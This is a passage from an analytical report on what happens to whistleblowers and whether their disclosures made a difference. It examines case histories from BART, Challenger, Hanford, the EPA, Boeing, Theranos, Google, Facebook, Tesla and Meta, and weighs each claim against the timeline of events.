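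Even the top of the range is below the 82% that Dyck and colleagues found and the roughly 80% in the False Claims Act lawsuits. One likely reason is that Beri and Baker left an entry blank when they were unsure, while employees who sue have good reason to list every slight. The rate is still higher than in any of the broad workforce surveys that asked people directly about bad treatment or retaliation.

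Four people received death threats, three of them employees of private companies: an aircraft engine maker, a nuclear services firm and a Swiss bank. Four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them were later exposed.

The finding that whistleblowing helped some careers should be read with caution, because Beri and Baker's example, Erin Brockovich, never worked for the company involved and so had no job there to lose. She helped bring a pollution case against the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, received $2.5 million from the settlement and became a well-known campaigner.

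Beri and Baker acknowledge that a sample of successful disclosures cannot show what separates success from failure. They tried to compensate by recording earlier reports that had failed and looking at colleagues who had kept quiet. They also warn that famous cases differ from ordinary ones, and expect far more than 13% of whistleblowers in general to seek anonymity.

They do not discuss how success might affect the career figures, but it probably makes the figures look better. A person whose warning proved right can build a new career on that reputation, as Brockovich did. Somebody who lost a job over a warning nobody acted on does not have that option, and is unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers.

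## Case histories from engineering and the environment

Unlike counts of dismissals, case histories can show how a warning travels through an organisation, or why two people who gave the same warning fared differently, at least where investigators later documented the dispute in detail. Four of the five cases here come from large engineering projects and one from a government agency that assesses chemicals.

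### Three engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit

Around 1970, three engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a public rail system then under construction around San Francisco, came to doubt the equipment meant to run its trains automatically. Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had spent ten months with the Westinghouse team building it. He predicted that once the whole system was running, a fault would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, had similar doubts. Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, thought that nobody was properly supervising the installation and testing, and that BART's announced opening dates were unrealistic.

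All three engineers went to their managers first. Hjortsvang had written memos since April 1969, and managers warned Blankenzee not to become a "troublemaker", according to Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, which draws on more than 40 letters, memos, reports and news articles. Late in 1971 the engineers approached Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. They were still reporting internally, but Helix took the dispute to the press. Hjortsvang had thought going to the press was the worst thing that could happen to their proposals, as Friedlander notes in *Case three engineers vs BART*. In February 1972 the board heard a consultant present the engineers' criticisms, then backed its managers by ten votes to two.

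Managers worked out who had gone to Helix and in early March told the three engineers to resign or be fired. They refused to resign and were fired. BART gave them no written reasons and would not explain the dismissals to their professional society or to Unger, who openly sided with them, so the employer's account is mostly missing. Hjortsvang said the general manager had accused them of disloyalty. Blankenzee alleged that BART officials later discouraged other employers from hiring him.

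The engineers sued for $885,000 and settled in 1975 for a reported $75,000 between them. They were short of money and had damaged their case by falsely telling managers that they were not behind Helix's intervention. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had just asked the court to rule that an engineer's employment contract includes a duty to protect public safety, but because of the settlement, the court never decided this.

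The engineers' concerns proved largely correct. On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, the automatic control failed and a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several people. A report to the state legislature by A. A. Post found mismanagement, and a panel of senior engineers broadly confirmed the criticisms. BART spent millions of dollars more on the system and was still running a limited service six years after opening, though Unger says the system eventually provided very good service.

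The accident might have forced these repairs even if the engineers had kept quiet. But before his dismissal, Bruder had telephoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers, which investigated and sent its findings to the state senate in June, more than three months before the accident. Post's report did not mention the three engineers, but he acknowledged the society's report as the starting point for his own. So there is good evidence that the disclosure led to the official inquiry, but not that it made BART repair the trains sooner.

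### Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald

Morton Thiokol made the solid rocket boosters for NASA's space shuttle. It built each booster in segments, with rubber O-rings in the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. Roger Boisjoly, a seal expert there, warned in a 1985 memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if the company did not solve the seal problems, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. Hot gas had leaked past O-rings on several flights, and the damage was worse in the cold. Allan McDonald supervised the engineers working on the problem.

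Their internal warnings had some effect. Thiokol set up a task force on the seals in August 1985. On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next day's launch of the shuttle Challenger, the engineers convinced company executives to advise NASA against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the evidence, which included one case of gas getting past a seal at 75°F. Thiokol's executives then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. They later said that the engineers had been unable to prove that launching was unsafe. Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

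McDonald and Boisjoly went outside the company after the disaster. In February, at a closed hearing of the presidential commission investigating it, a NASA manager said that everyone had concluded the temperatures were no problem. McDonald, who was sitting at the back of the room, spoke up and told the commission that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. Boisjoly recalls in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment* that he gave a commission member a packet of his memos, which upset the company's lawyer. He also described the argument over the launch to National Public Radio, which kept his name secret at the time.

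By the spring, Thiokol had moved both men to jobs in which they no longer dealt with NASA. "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job," McDonald told the commission, in testimony quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. The company denied demoting or punishing anybody. Its chief executive, Charles Locke, later told a House committee that McDonald had criticised NASA harshly and that the company wanted to avoid friction while the two organisations redesigned the joint. He admitted that the company had not considered how the transfers would look, and he apologised for saying in the press that employees were not paid to "wander around the country gossiping with people".

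*The Challenger Commission* (Halvorson and Moore, 1986) reports that on 2 June Thiokol announced that McDonald would head the redesign and Boisjoly would have a key role in it. McDonald became a vice president and stayed until he retired in 2001 (KPBS, 2021). But Boisjoly went on sick leave seven weeks after the announcement and never returned. He then received disability pay of 60% of his former salary. The Independent's *Engineer's seven years of misery for telling truth* reports that he had a heart condition, double vision, anxiety and depression, and could not work for five years. He later set up his own engineering consultancy.

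Boisjoly also sued Thiokol, once on his own behalf and once on the government's. The Justice Department declined to join the second suit, and a federal judge dismissed both. In his ruling, *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc*, Winder (1988) wrote that threatening an employee's job and discrediting him was "certainly not desirable behavior" but not outrageous enough to support a claim for emotional distress.

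### Did Congress save McDonald's job?

McDonald had expected to lose his job. According to the Press Herald, he said that the commission and certain members of Congress "read the riot act" to his managers and that this "saved my job, frankly." The timing is consistent with his account. The commission published the testimony about the transfers on 10 May 1986. Four days later Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, was pressing for a ban on new NASA contracts for Thiokol until officials had established how it was treating the engineers. More than 30 senators sent a letter of protest and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*. The company announced the new jobs about three weeks after the testimony became public.

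Congress probably never passed Markey's resolution, contrary to a popular version of the story. The U.S. Army's *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster* states that both houses passed it, and that McDonald is the only American whose job an act of Congress has restored. But the Congressional Record Index's entry for the company, *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986), lists remarks on the resolution on two days in May and no vote. The threat alone may have been enough to get McDonald his job back, because Thiokol's $800 million contract with NASA was up for renewal that year.

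Thiokol was under pressure from Congress and also from the commission, whose chairman had called the suggestion of retaliation "shocking" and said that the men deserved promotion. The company also had its own reasons to put a man the commission trusted in charge of the repair. It needed people who understood the joint, and the Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch* reports that it was already demoting or reassigning executives who had approved the launch. Still, it seems very unlikely that Thiokol would have put him in charge that quickly if nobody in Washington had complained.

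Political pressure was applied on behalf of both men, so it cannot explain why they fared so differently. Boisjoly called their reinstatement "superficial". He wrote that McDonald had simply got his old job back and that senior managers were actually running the redesign, although he left too early to see McDonald's later career. A senior executive had rebuked Boisjoly for airing the company's dirty laundry, and some colleagues believed that the testimony was hurting the company. Congress could not make colleagues treat him decently, even though it could threaten a contract.

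The disaster itself also harmed him. In his lawsuit, he blamed his post-traumatic stress partly on the explosion. Bob Ebeling, another engineer who had opposed the launch, felt guilty about it for 30 years. McDonald called the redesign work "the best therapy in the world", and the work may well have protected him. But he may have been able to do it because he was less ill to begin with.

The shuttle flew again in 1988 with redesigned joints. NASA would almost certainly have had to redesign them even without the engineers' evidence, since by 1 February 1986 it had released film of a flame coming from the side of the booster. The evidence made more difference to what the commission learned about the decision to launch. Four senior officials told the commission that they had never heard about Thiokol's objections, and NASA changed its procedures so that such objections would reach the launch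 team.

The change did not last or did not go far enough. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators again blamed barriers that stopped safety information and dissent from getting through. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, still regrets not telling NASA on the call that the engineers disagreed. He has been giving talks on the subject to NASA managers since April 2025.

### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

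The Hanford site in Washington State stores about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste from making nuclear weapons. Walter Tamosaitis, an employee of the contractor URS, managed research for a plant there that would turn the waste into glass. He doubted that the plant's mixers could keep solid particles moving in its tanks. If the particles settled, they could trap explosive hydrogen or, in the worst case, bring together enough plutonium to start a nuclear chain reaction.

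In mid-2010 Tamosaitis objected inside the project when Bechtel, the main contractor, prepared to declare the mixing problem solved in time for a deadline that affected its fee. Within days he was off the project, and URS gave him a basement office and little to do. He then wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that oversees safety at such sites.

URS laid him off in 2013. It denied retaliating and settled his lawsuit for $4.1 million in 2015. He and two other whistleblowers also filed a separate suit accusing the contractors of charging the government for substandard work. Bechtel and URS's new owner settled it for $125 million in 2016 without admitting liability.

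The safety board investigated after receiving his letter and concluded in 2011 that the project's safety culture was flawed. In 2012 the Department of Energy stopped building the part of the plant that contained the disputed tanks. In October 2025 the plant began turning some of the less radioactive waste into glass, using a process that bypasses that part.

Tamosaitis's letter clearly set off the inquiry into safety culture, but it is less clear that it stopped the construction. A panel of outside experts had identified the mixing problem in 2006, the safety board was already examining it, and other senior people on the project also had doubts. He may have lost his job over a problem that the government would have had to face eventually, although officially declaring it solved could have delayed that for years.

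### Chemical assessments at the Environmental Protection Agency

Before a company can sell a new chemical in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to assess its risks. In 2021 four EPA scientists said that managers were removing or playing down hazards such as cancer in these assessments, sometimes without telling the scientist who had written the assessment. When an assessment leaves out a hazard, workers can lose the warning or restrictions that would have protected them.

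The scientists first argued with their managers. Then, with help from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government whistleblowers, they took their complaint to the agency's inspector general and to Congress, and spoke to journalists.

The scientists kept their government jobs but described hostile treatment, poor appraisals and unwanted transfers. In September 2024 the inspector general found that managers had retaliated against three of them. Much of the mistreatment came before the scientists went public, when they were only disagreeing with their managers. This supports Brown's suggestion that bad treatment can cause outside reports as well as result from them.

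The retaliation findings did not settle who was right about the chemicals. Toxicologists can interpret the same animal study differently, and a manager is entitled to overrule a subordinate, but the record should show who changed the assessment and why. In 2023 the inspector general had found that the programme lacked complete guidance for its staff and needed better records of its decisions.

The EPA announced new advisory groups on chemical science in October 2021, a few months after the disclosure. A new administration had taken office that January and promised to protect scientific work from interference, so it might have made similar changes without the complaint. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the EPA's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A few months later the agency said it would assign more scientists to clear a backlog of over 500 new chemicals.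 Extra staff could improve the reviews, but the scientists had complained partly about pressure to finish them quickly.

### John Barnett at Boeing

John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's 787 Dreamliner factory in South Carolina. He said that workers left sharp metal shavings near the wiring for the flight controls, and that faulty parts had gone missing, some of which had probably ended up in aircraft. He also said that a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems in one test had failed.

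He complained to managers for years and then to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2017 he retired early and filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, saying that managers had harassed him and held back his career. Two years later he told his story to the press. Boeing denied retaliating. The department initially rejected his complaint, and he appealed.

Barnett died in March 2024, partway through giving evidence in that appeal. The police concluded that he had killed himself. His family sued Boeing in 2025, blaming years of mistreatment for his post-traumatic stress and depression, and Boeing settled the same year for at least $50,000. No court decided whether Boeing had retaliated or was to blame for his death.

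Investigators confirmed part of what he had reported. In 2017 the FAA found that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 faulty parts and ordered the company to correct the problem. The FAA also told Boeing to clear metal shavings from 787s before delivering them. Boeing acknowledged that a supplier had sent it some defective oxygen bottles, but said it had not installed any of them in aircraft.

Barnett probably deserves some credit for the 2017 orders, which dealt with the faults he had described. The much tougher supervision of Boeing in later years had other causes, mainly two crashes of the 737 Max and the loss of a panel from another 737 in flight in January 2024, which involved a different aircraft from a different factory. Boeing also stopped delivering 787s for much of 2021 and 2022, but mainly because of tiny gaps in the fuselage.

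### Volkswagen and testing from outside

In the Volkswagen diesel fraud, people outside the company found the evidence. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit called the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable measuring equipment to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen model emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, even though it had passed its laboratory test. Californian and federal regulators pursued the discrepancy. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software that recognised laboratory tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. It had sold about 11 million cars with this software.

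Insiders matter most when the evidence never leaves the organisation. People inside Volkswagen had known about the fraud for years, and in May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers over it. But the researchers did not need an informant, because anyone could obtain a car and measure its emissions. In contrast, only people inside the EPA could have compared a scientist's draft with the version a manager had edited, and only people at Thiokol and NASA knew about the argument the night before the launch.

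### What five famous cases have in common

All of these whistleblowers were specialists who raised the problem internally before going to anyone outside. In Beri and Baker's wider sample, more than 80% of the whistleblowers made their last report to an outside recipient. Most of the employers were also under pressure to meet a deadline for a rail opening, a shuttle launch or a payment, which the warning threatened to delay.

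Only BART fired its critics straight away. Thiokol, URS and the EPA's managers moved theirs to other work, which let the employer say that nobody had lost a job. In every case, an outside body with technical knowledge eventually confirmed at least part of the warning. This seldom helped the whistleblower much. The BART engineers had already lost their jobs when the experts agreed with them, and Barnett was still fighting his case seven years after the FAA's findings.

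Because of selection bias, five famous cases cannot show how often warnings are right. Before Challenger, inspectors had reportedly found damaged seals after 12 of 24 shuttle flights, and all of those flights had landed safely. An engineer who had tried to stop one of them would have looked mistaken, and few people would know his name today. The cases also cannot show whether McDonald's route back would work for someone whose employer did not depend on a government contract.

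## Case histories from internet and consumer technology companies

Congress could pressure Thiokol because the company needed a NASA contract. Internet and consumer technology companies earn most of their money from advertisers and the public, so the insiders in the following five cases had to seek help elsewhere. They went to a laboratory inspector, a car safety regulator, senators, newspapers and a book publisher, with very different results.

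### Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz at Theranos

Theranos, a Californian start-up, sold blood tests that it said needed only a few drops from a finger. Investors valued it at about $9 billion in 2014. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, both recent graduates, worked there for less than a year in 2013 and 2014. They saw that the company's own testing machine, the Edison, often failed routine quality checks. In one set of experiments, the Edison detected about 65% of known syphilis cases on the first run and 80% on the second, but the company reported 95%.

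They also saw how Theranos avoided an outside check. American laboratories must regularly test samples from an independent body that already knows the correct results. Theranos ran these samples on ordinary commercial machines but tested some patients' samples on the Edison, so the check could not reveal the Edison's errors.

Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung both complained internally at Theranos. Shultz emailed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and resigned after her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sent him an insulting reply. Cheung raised her concerns with Balwani and left soon afterwards. Shultz's grandfather, the former US Secretary of State George Shultz, was a director, which gave them unusual access to the board. He listened to them but believed Holmes.

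Shultz had already written to New York health officials under a false name, and both he and Cheung later spoke to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*. In September 2015 Cheung complained to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies laboratories.

Theranos responded through the law firm of David Boies, one of the best-known litigators in the country. Two of the firm's lawyers surprised Shultz with legal papers at his grandfather's house and pressed him to say who was talking to the newspaper. He refused to sign anything, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. A letter threatening a lawsuit reached Cheung at an address that almost nobody knew, and she concluded that someone was following her. When the *Journal* published its first article that October, Theranos blamed "inexperienced and disgruntled former employees".

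CMS inspectors arrived at Theranos the same month Cheung complained. In January 2016 the agency told the company that its laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in July it revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Holmes from running one for two years. Theranos cancelled two years of Edison results and closed in 2018. Cheung testified at Holmes's trial. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

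Theranos might have collapsed without either Cheung or Shultz. Carreyrou's most important early source was a former director of the laboratory, and inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration were at the company in August 2015, before Cheung wrote her letter. But Cheung told inspectors where to look, and her letter came just before the inspection that closed the laboratory, so the causal link is stronger here than in most cases.

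### Jack Poulson and Google's search engine for China

In August 2018 the news site The Intercept, relying on an anonymous source, revealed that Google was secretly building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Jack Poulson, a research scientist who worked on Google's search results in other languages, learned of the project from the article.

Poulson spent about a month asking for explanations inside Google before he resigned, according to AIWI. He then stated his reasons publicly and wrote to a Senate committee. He told the senators that a prototype linked people's searches to their phone numbers and that Google had drawn up a list of banned terms, including "student protest". His letter gave legislators specific claims to put to the company, which a public resignation usually doesn't do.

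Poulson gave up a well-paid job, but Google did not sue him, and he later founded Tech Inquiry, a non-profit that investigates technology companies. He left voluntarily and took no large cache of documents, which may explain why he faced no worse consequences.

Google described Dragonfly as exploratory. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress in December 2018 that the company had no plans to launch a search service in China, though he acknowledged that more than 100 people had worked on the project at one point. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended Dragonfly.

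AIWI says Poulson's advocacy contributed to the termination of Dragonfly, which may be true, but others probably contributed more. About 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest before he left. Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to drop the project in October. In December The Intercept reported that Google's privacy staff had objected to how the engineers obtained data on Chinese searches, and that the engineers had then lost access to it. If that report is right, colleagues who stayed and used their ordinary authority may have done more to stop Dragonfly than anyone who resigned.

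The anonymous source deserves more credit than Poulson. Without the first article, there would have been no letter for the 1,400 employees to sign, and Poulson would not have known he had a reason to leave.

### Frances Haugen and Sophie Zhang at Facebook

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager on a team that dealt with election interference and misinformation. Facebook broke up the team after the 2020 American election. Before she left in May 2021, she photographed her screen to copy tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. The pages included a finding that 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse.

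Haugen prepared unusually well. She had been in touch with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter since late 2020, and she engaged lawyers from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit, before the newspaper published anything. No American regulator had general authority over the effects of social media, so the lawyers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accusing Facebook of misleading its investors. The newspaper began its series in September 2021. Haugen revealed her identity on television on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later. She told the *New York Times* that she could afford to do this because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time.

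Facebook said that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a meeting where top executives made decisions. It also disputed her reading of the research, pointing out that on 11 of 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped them than said it harmed them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that the company did not put profit before safety. Facebook did not dispute that the documents were real, and it did not sue her.

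Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, had left Facebook a year earlier with a warning that was arguably just as serious. She had found networks of fake accounts and pages that supported the president of Honduras and the ruling party of Azerbaijan, and she spent much of her time at the company trying to persuade managers to remove them. Facebook took down the Honduran network nearly a year after she reported it and the Azerbaijani one shortly after she left.

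Facebook fired Zhang in September 2020, citing poor performance. She turned down about $64,000 in severance because it came with a non-disparagement agreement. On her last day she posted a long memo for her colleagues, and journalists obtained it before she was ready to go public. She told her full story to the *Guardian* in April 2021. Facebook said that it disagreed with her account of its priorities and that it had removed more than 100 networks of this kind.

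Both women had inside knowledge and documents, but Haugen received far more attention. Her preparation explains some of the difference, since she controlled the timing and arrived in Washington with lawyers and press advisers. The subject probably mattered at least as much, because American senators have teenage constituents but few voters who follow Honduran politics. Zhang's internal reports got the two networks removed, a more direct result than most of those attributed to Haugen.

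On 27 September 2021, two weeks after the first article based on Haugen's disclosures, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In May, 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states and territories, had asked Facebook to abandon the plan. It was therefore already in trouble, and the articles probably determined when Facebook paused it.

### Haugen's effect on legislation and lawsuits

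AIWI writes that Haugen's testimony "directly shaped" the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. The dates make this claim hard to accept as stated.

| | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| First full text published | 15 December 2020 | 12 May 2021 |
| Haugen's documents appear in the press | September 2021 | September 2021 |
| Haugen gives evidence to legislators | 8 November 2021 | 25 October 2021 |
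| Law adopted | October 2022 | October 2023 |

The European Commission's 2020 draft already required the largest platforms to assess the risks they posed to society, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. These are the parts of the law closest to what Haugen asked for. The British government had set out its plan for a legal duty of care towards users in April 2019, two months before she joined Facebook.

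Any effect Haugen had on the content of the laws should appear in what legislators added later. The final European act bans advertising that uses personal data to target children, a ban the Commission had not proposed. Haugen's documents about teenagers may have helped win votes for it. But the European Parliament had called for tighter limits on targeted advertising in October 2020, so the idea did not come from her.

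In Britain, a joint committee of Parliament was already examining the draft bill when Haugen gave evidence, a week after Zhang. The committee drew on Haugen's evidence repeatedly in its report of December 2021. Over the next two years, ministers and legislators strengthened the bill's protections for children, and many of them credited bereaved parents. The best known of these parents was Ian Russell, whose daughter Molly killed herself in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm online.

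Legislators credited Haugen with less than AIWI does. Damian Collins, who chaired the British committee, said she had strengthened the case for an independent regulator with power to inspect technology companies. Anna Cavazzini, who chaired the European Parliament committee that heard her, said the revelations showed an urgent need for democratic rules. Both were describing support for laws they already wanted. Such support can still matter a great deal, since companies were lobbying to weaken both laws, but nobody can say which clauses would have been lost without her.

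The evidence that Haugen influenced American lawsuits is stronger. In November 2021 a group of state attorneys general began investigating the effects of Instagram on young people, citing press reports about research by its owner, Meta (formerly Facebook). Ruwitch (2026) reports in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* that 29 states sued in 2023, alleging that Meta designed its apps to be addictive to children, knew the risks and hid them from the public. These allegations were close to what Haugen had told the Senate.

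The trial opened in California in August 2026. Just before it began, Meta asked the judge to sanction the states over evidence that Meta said had been lost or destroyed. The sanctions would have kept a Meta whistleblower from testifying. The judge refused and called the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

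Meta settled in the second week of the trial, while the head of Instagram was testifying. It agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states and to add safety features such as a cap on daily use, as Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The states will receive the money over ten years, and Meta's revenue in 2025 alone was $201 billion. The company said it was building on its "longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens" and urged its rivals to adopt similar measures.

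Insiders clearly played a part in this litigation, but the settlement does not show how large a part. Once the states sued, they could question Meta's executives under oath and compel the company to hand over documents, so they no longer depended on what Haugen had photographed. Many of the same attorneys general had also opposed Instagram for children before they heard of her. Her disclosure probably led the states to investigate sooner and showed them which research to ask for.

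### Lukasz Krupski and the Tesla recall

Lukasz Krupski worked as a service technician for Tesla in Norway. In 2019 he burned his hands while stopping a fire at a company event, and Elon Musk, the chief executive, thanked him by email. Krupski then complained to managers about unsafe working conditions, and he says they turned against him.

He later discovered he could find confidential files from across the company through its internal search system. He copied about 100 gigabytes of them and gave them to the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, which began publishing stories in May 2023. The files contained more than 2,400 customer complaints about cars accelerating by themselves and more than 1,500 about brakes, including cars that braked for no reason. He also spoke to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require carmakers to recall unsafe vehicles.

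The files also contained personal data on tens of thousands of Tesla employees. A lawyer for the company told *Handelsblatt* that a disgruntled former employee had abused his access. Tesla sued two former employees over the leak, and courts had their electronic devices seized. The personal data gave Tesla a plausible reason to go to court that was unrelated to brakes. A narrower selection of files might not have given it one.

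According to AIWI, Krupski won both of the legal cases he brought against Tesla, but he received only about £10,000 in compensation and was still unemployed when AIWI published its account in 2026.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States, nearly all it had sold there. The recall concerned Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA thought Autopilot did too little to make drivers pay attention. AIWI says Krupski's reports contributed to the recall and "triggered ongoing federal investigations into self-driving technology".

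In August 2021, the agency had opened the investigation that led to the recall, after 11 incidents in which Teslas using driver assistance hit parked emergency vehicles or otherwise crashed at emergency scenes. It expanded the investigation in June 2022, almost a year before *Handelsblatt* published anything, and eventually reviewed 956 crashes. Tesla had already disclosed in January 2023 that the Justice Department was asking for documents about its driver assistance systems. So the claim that Krupski triggered the investigations looks wrong for the ones that mattered most here.

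His files also dealt mainly with a technical defect, cars braking for no reason, whereas the recall was about drivers who trusted the system too much. Regulators seldom name their informants, so he may have given NHTSA useful information in private, but the crash investigation is enough to explain the recall.

Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall. Its fix was a software update that added more warnings for drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked, because updated cars had continued to crash. Even if Krupski contributed to the recall, it is unclear how much safer the recall made the cars.

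### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta's arbitration case

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked on public policy at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and became a director. She says Zuckerberg was willing to give the Chinese government access to users' data in return for entering the Chinese market. She also says the company detected when teenage girls deleted selfies and showed them advertisements for beauty products at that moment.

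Wynn-Williams's dispute with Meta began over alleged sexual harassment. In the *Complaint* (2026) that opened her lawsuit, she alleges that her manager, Joel Kaplan, harassed her and that the company fired her in August 2017 while she was gathering evidence for investigators. Meta says that it fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that an investigation found her allegations misleading and unfounded.

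Two weeks later she signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. It also required the parties to settle disputes by arbitration, in private before an arbitrator instead of in court. She says she had no real choice because she was ill, needed the health insurance and was trying to recover more than $300,000 she had spent on executives' travel and other business costs. Meta says she agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

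Wynn-Williams also lost 13,167 unvested shares when she was fired. They were worth roughly $2.2 million that day, though she values them at about $8 million, using the 2026 price. She lost them seven years before she reported anything outside the company, so they are a cost of her dismissal, not of her later disclosures.

In April 2024 she sent the SEC a 78-page report on China and other matters, and in March 2025 she complained to the Justice Department. She had also written a memoir, *Careless People*, due for publication on 11 March 2025. She says she relied on Meta's statements in 2018 and 2022 that it would not force harassment claims into arbitration or stop staff from discussing workplace conduct.

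Meta began an arbitration case four days before publication. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing without Wynn-Williams and found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" if he did not act. She says she missed the hearing because Meta had notified her through an old email address that no longer worked. Gowen ordered her to stop promoting the book and to make no critical comments about Meta, even if she believed them to be true. He could not stop the publisher, Macmillan, because it had never signed the severance agreement.

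Fortune (2025) quoted a Meta spokesman as saying the ruling affirmed that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published". The order did not support that claim, and Macmillan stood by the memoir. Wynn-Williams points out that Gowen made no finding about the book's contents, and that Meta has never sued her for defamation, where truth would be a defence.

The order has hurt her more over time. Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause. It also asked for smaller penalties for appearances where she never mentioned Meta or the book, because other people there had promoted the book. One of Meta's lawyers attended an event and took photographs. She says she has declined hundreds of invitations and lost paid work speaking about other subjects, such as AI.

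At the Hay Festival in Wales in May 2026, she sat through a panel discussion without speaking. The order did not clearly require her silence. In March a second arbitrator had confirmed that she could speak about other subjects, but in April he warned that she would probably breach the order by making any appearance that she should expect to sell books. She says she kept silent partly out of fear and partly in protest. Meta asked for further penalties even though she had not spoken.

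In a court declaration, she says Meta reads the order as covering even her "private speech in my own home and with my own family", according to *Blueprint prize winner fights her gag order in court*, published by Blueprint for Free Speech, an organisation that supports whistleblowers and gave her a prize. In June 2026 she asked a federal court to cancel the order, and a judge heard arguments in August. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she was still under the order in early December and quotes her fear of ending up "crushed and bankrupted".

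The order restricted Wynn-Williams but did not suppress the book, which reached the top of the *New York Times* bestseller list. Meta has argued that the controversy over her silence increased sales. She also testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025, nine days after Gowen suggested that the order barred her from informal discussions with legislators. Meta declined to comment when a reporter asked whether it would seek penalties for the testimony.

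Her disclosures have brought attention and a Senate inquiry, but there is little sign that they have changed what Meta does. Meta called her testimony false and said its interest in China had been public knowledge for a decade. Meta is partly right, since the *New York Times* reported in 2016 that Facebook was building a censorship tool for the Chinese market. The $17 billion settlement also covered harm to teenagers, but the states had sued Meta more than a year before her book came out.

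### What seems to have helped

Copied documents made the insiders harder to dismiss. Facebook could dispute Haugen's interpretation of a survey, but it could not claim that she had invented the survey. Taking documents also exposed insiders to legal action, as Krupski found. Haugen took far more confidential material than Poulson did but suffered no worse consequences, perhaps because Facebook expected a lawsuit against her to look terrible while Congress was watching.

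Lawyers helped most when they were involved early. Haugen's lawyers had filed with the SEC before Facebook knew who she was. Shultz needed lawyers after Theranos had identified him, and by then they could do little except limit the damage. Wynn-Williams gave up much of her freedom to speak in a severance agreement she signed in 2017, long before she planned a book, and years of legal work have not yet restored it. The best time for her to get independent advice was probably before she signed.

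How long people could hold out depended on money. Haugen had investments, and Shultz's parents could come up with $400,000. Krupski is not known to have had either kind of support. A technician or junior laboratory worker with the same evidence but no savings might reasonably have stayed silent, so famous cases probably overrepresent people with savings or family money.

Colleagues who acted together succeeded most clearly at Google, which competes for engineers and could not easily dismiss 1,400 of them. At Theranos, Cheung and Shultz could at least confirm each other's observations, and the former laboratory director gave the newspaper a more senior source. Wynn-Williams was much more isolated, because she had left Meta eight years before her book appeared and its lawyers could concentrate on one person.

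Whether a regulator had power over the exact problem seems to have mattered most. CMS could close a laboratory, and did so within a year of Cheung's letter. The SEC can punish a company for misleading investors, but it cannot order a safer Instagram, and no American agency had clear authority to stop Google from building a censored search engine. The type of evidence may explain part of this pattern. An inspector can run the same blood sample through two machines and compare the results, while experts still disagree about how much Instagram harms teenagers.

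## Court and agency records: what legal protection delivers

The United States has no general law against punishing private-sector employees for whistleblowing. Congress has instead passed separate laws for railways, food, workplace safety, finance and other fields, and states and judges have filled some of the gaps, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. An employee is therefore protected only if a law covers the employer, the subject of the report and the person who received it.

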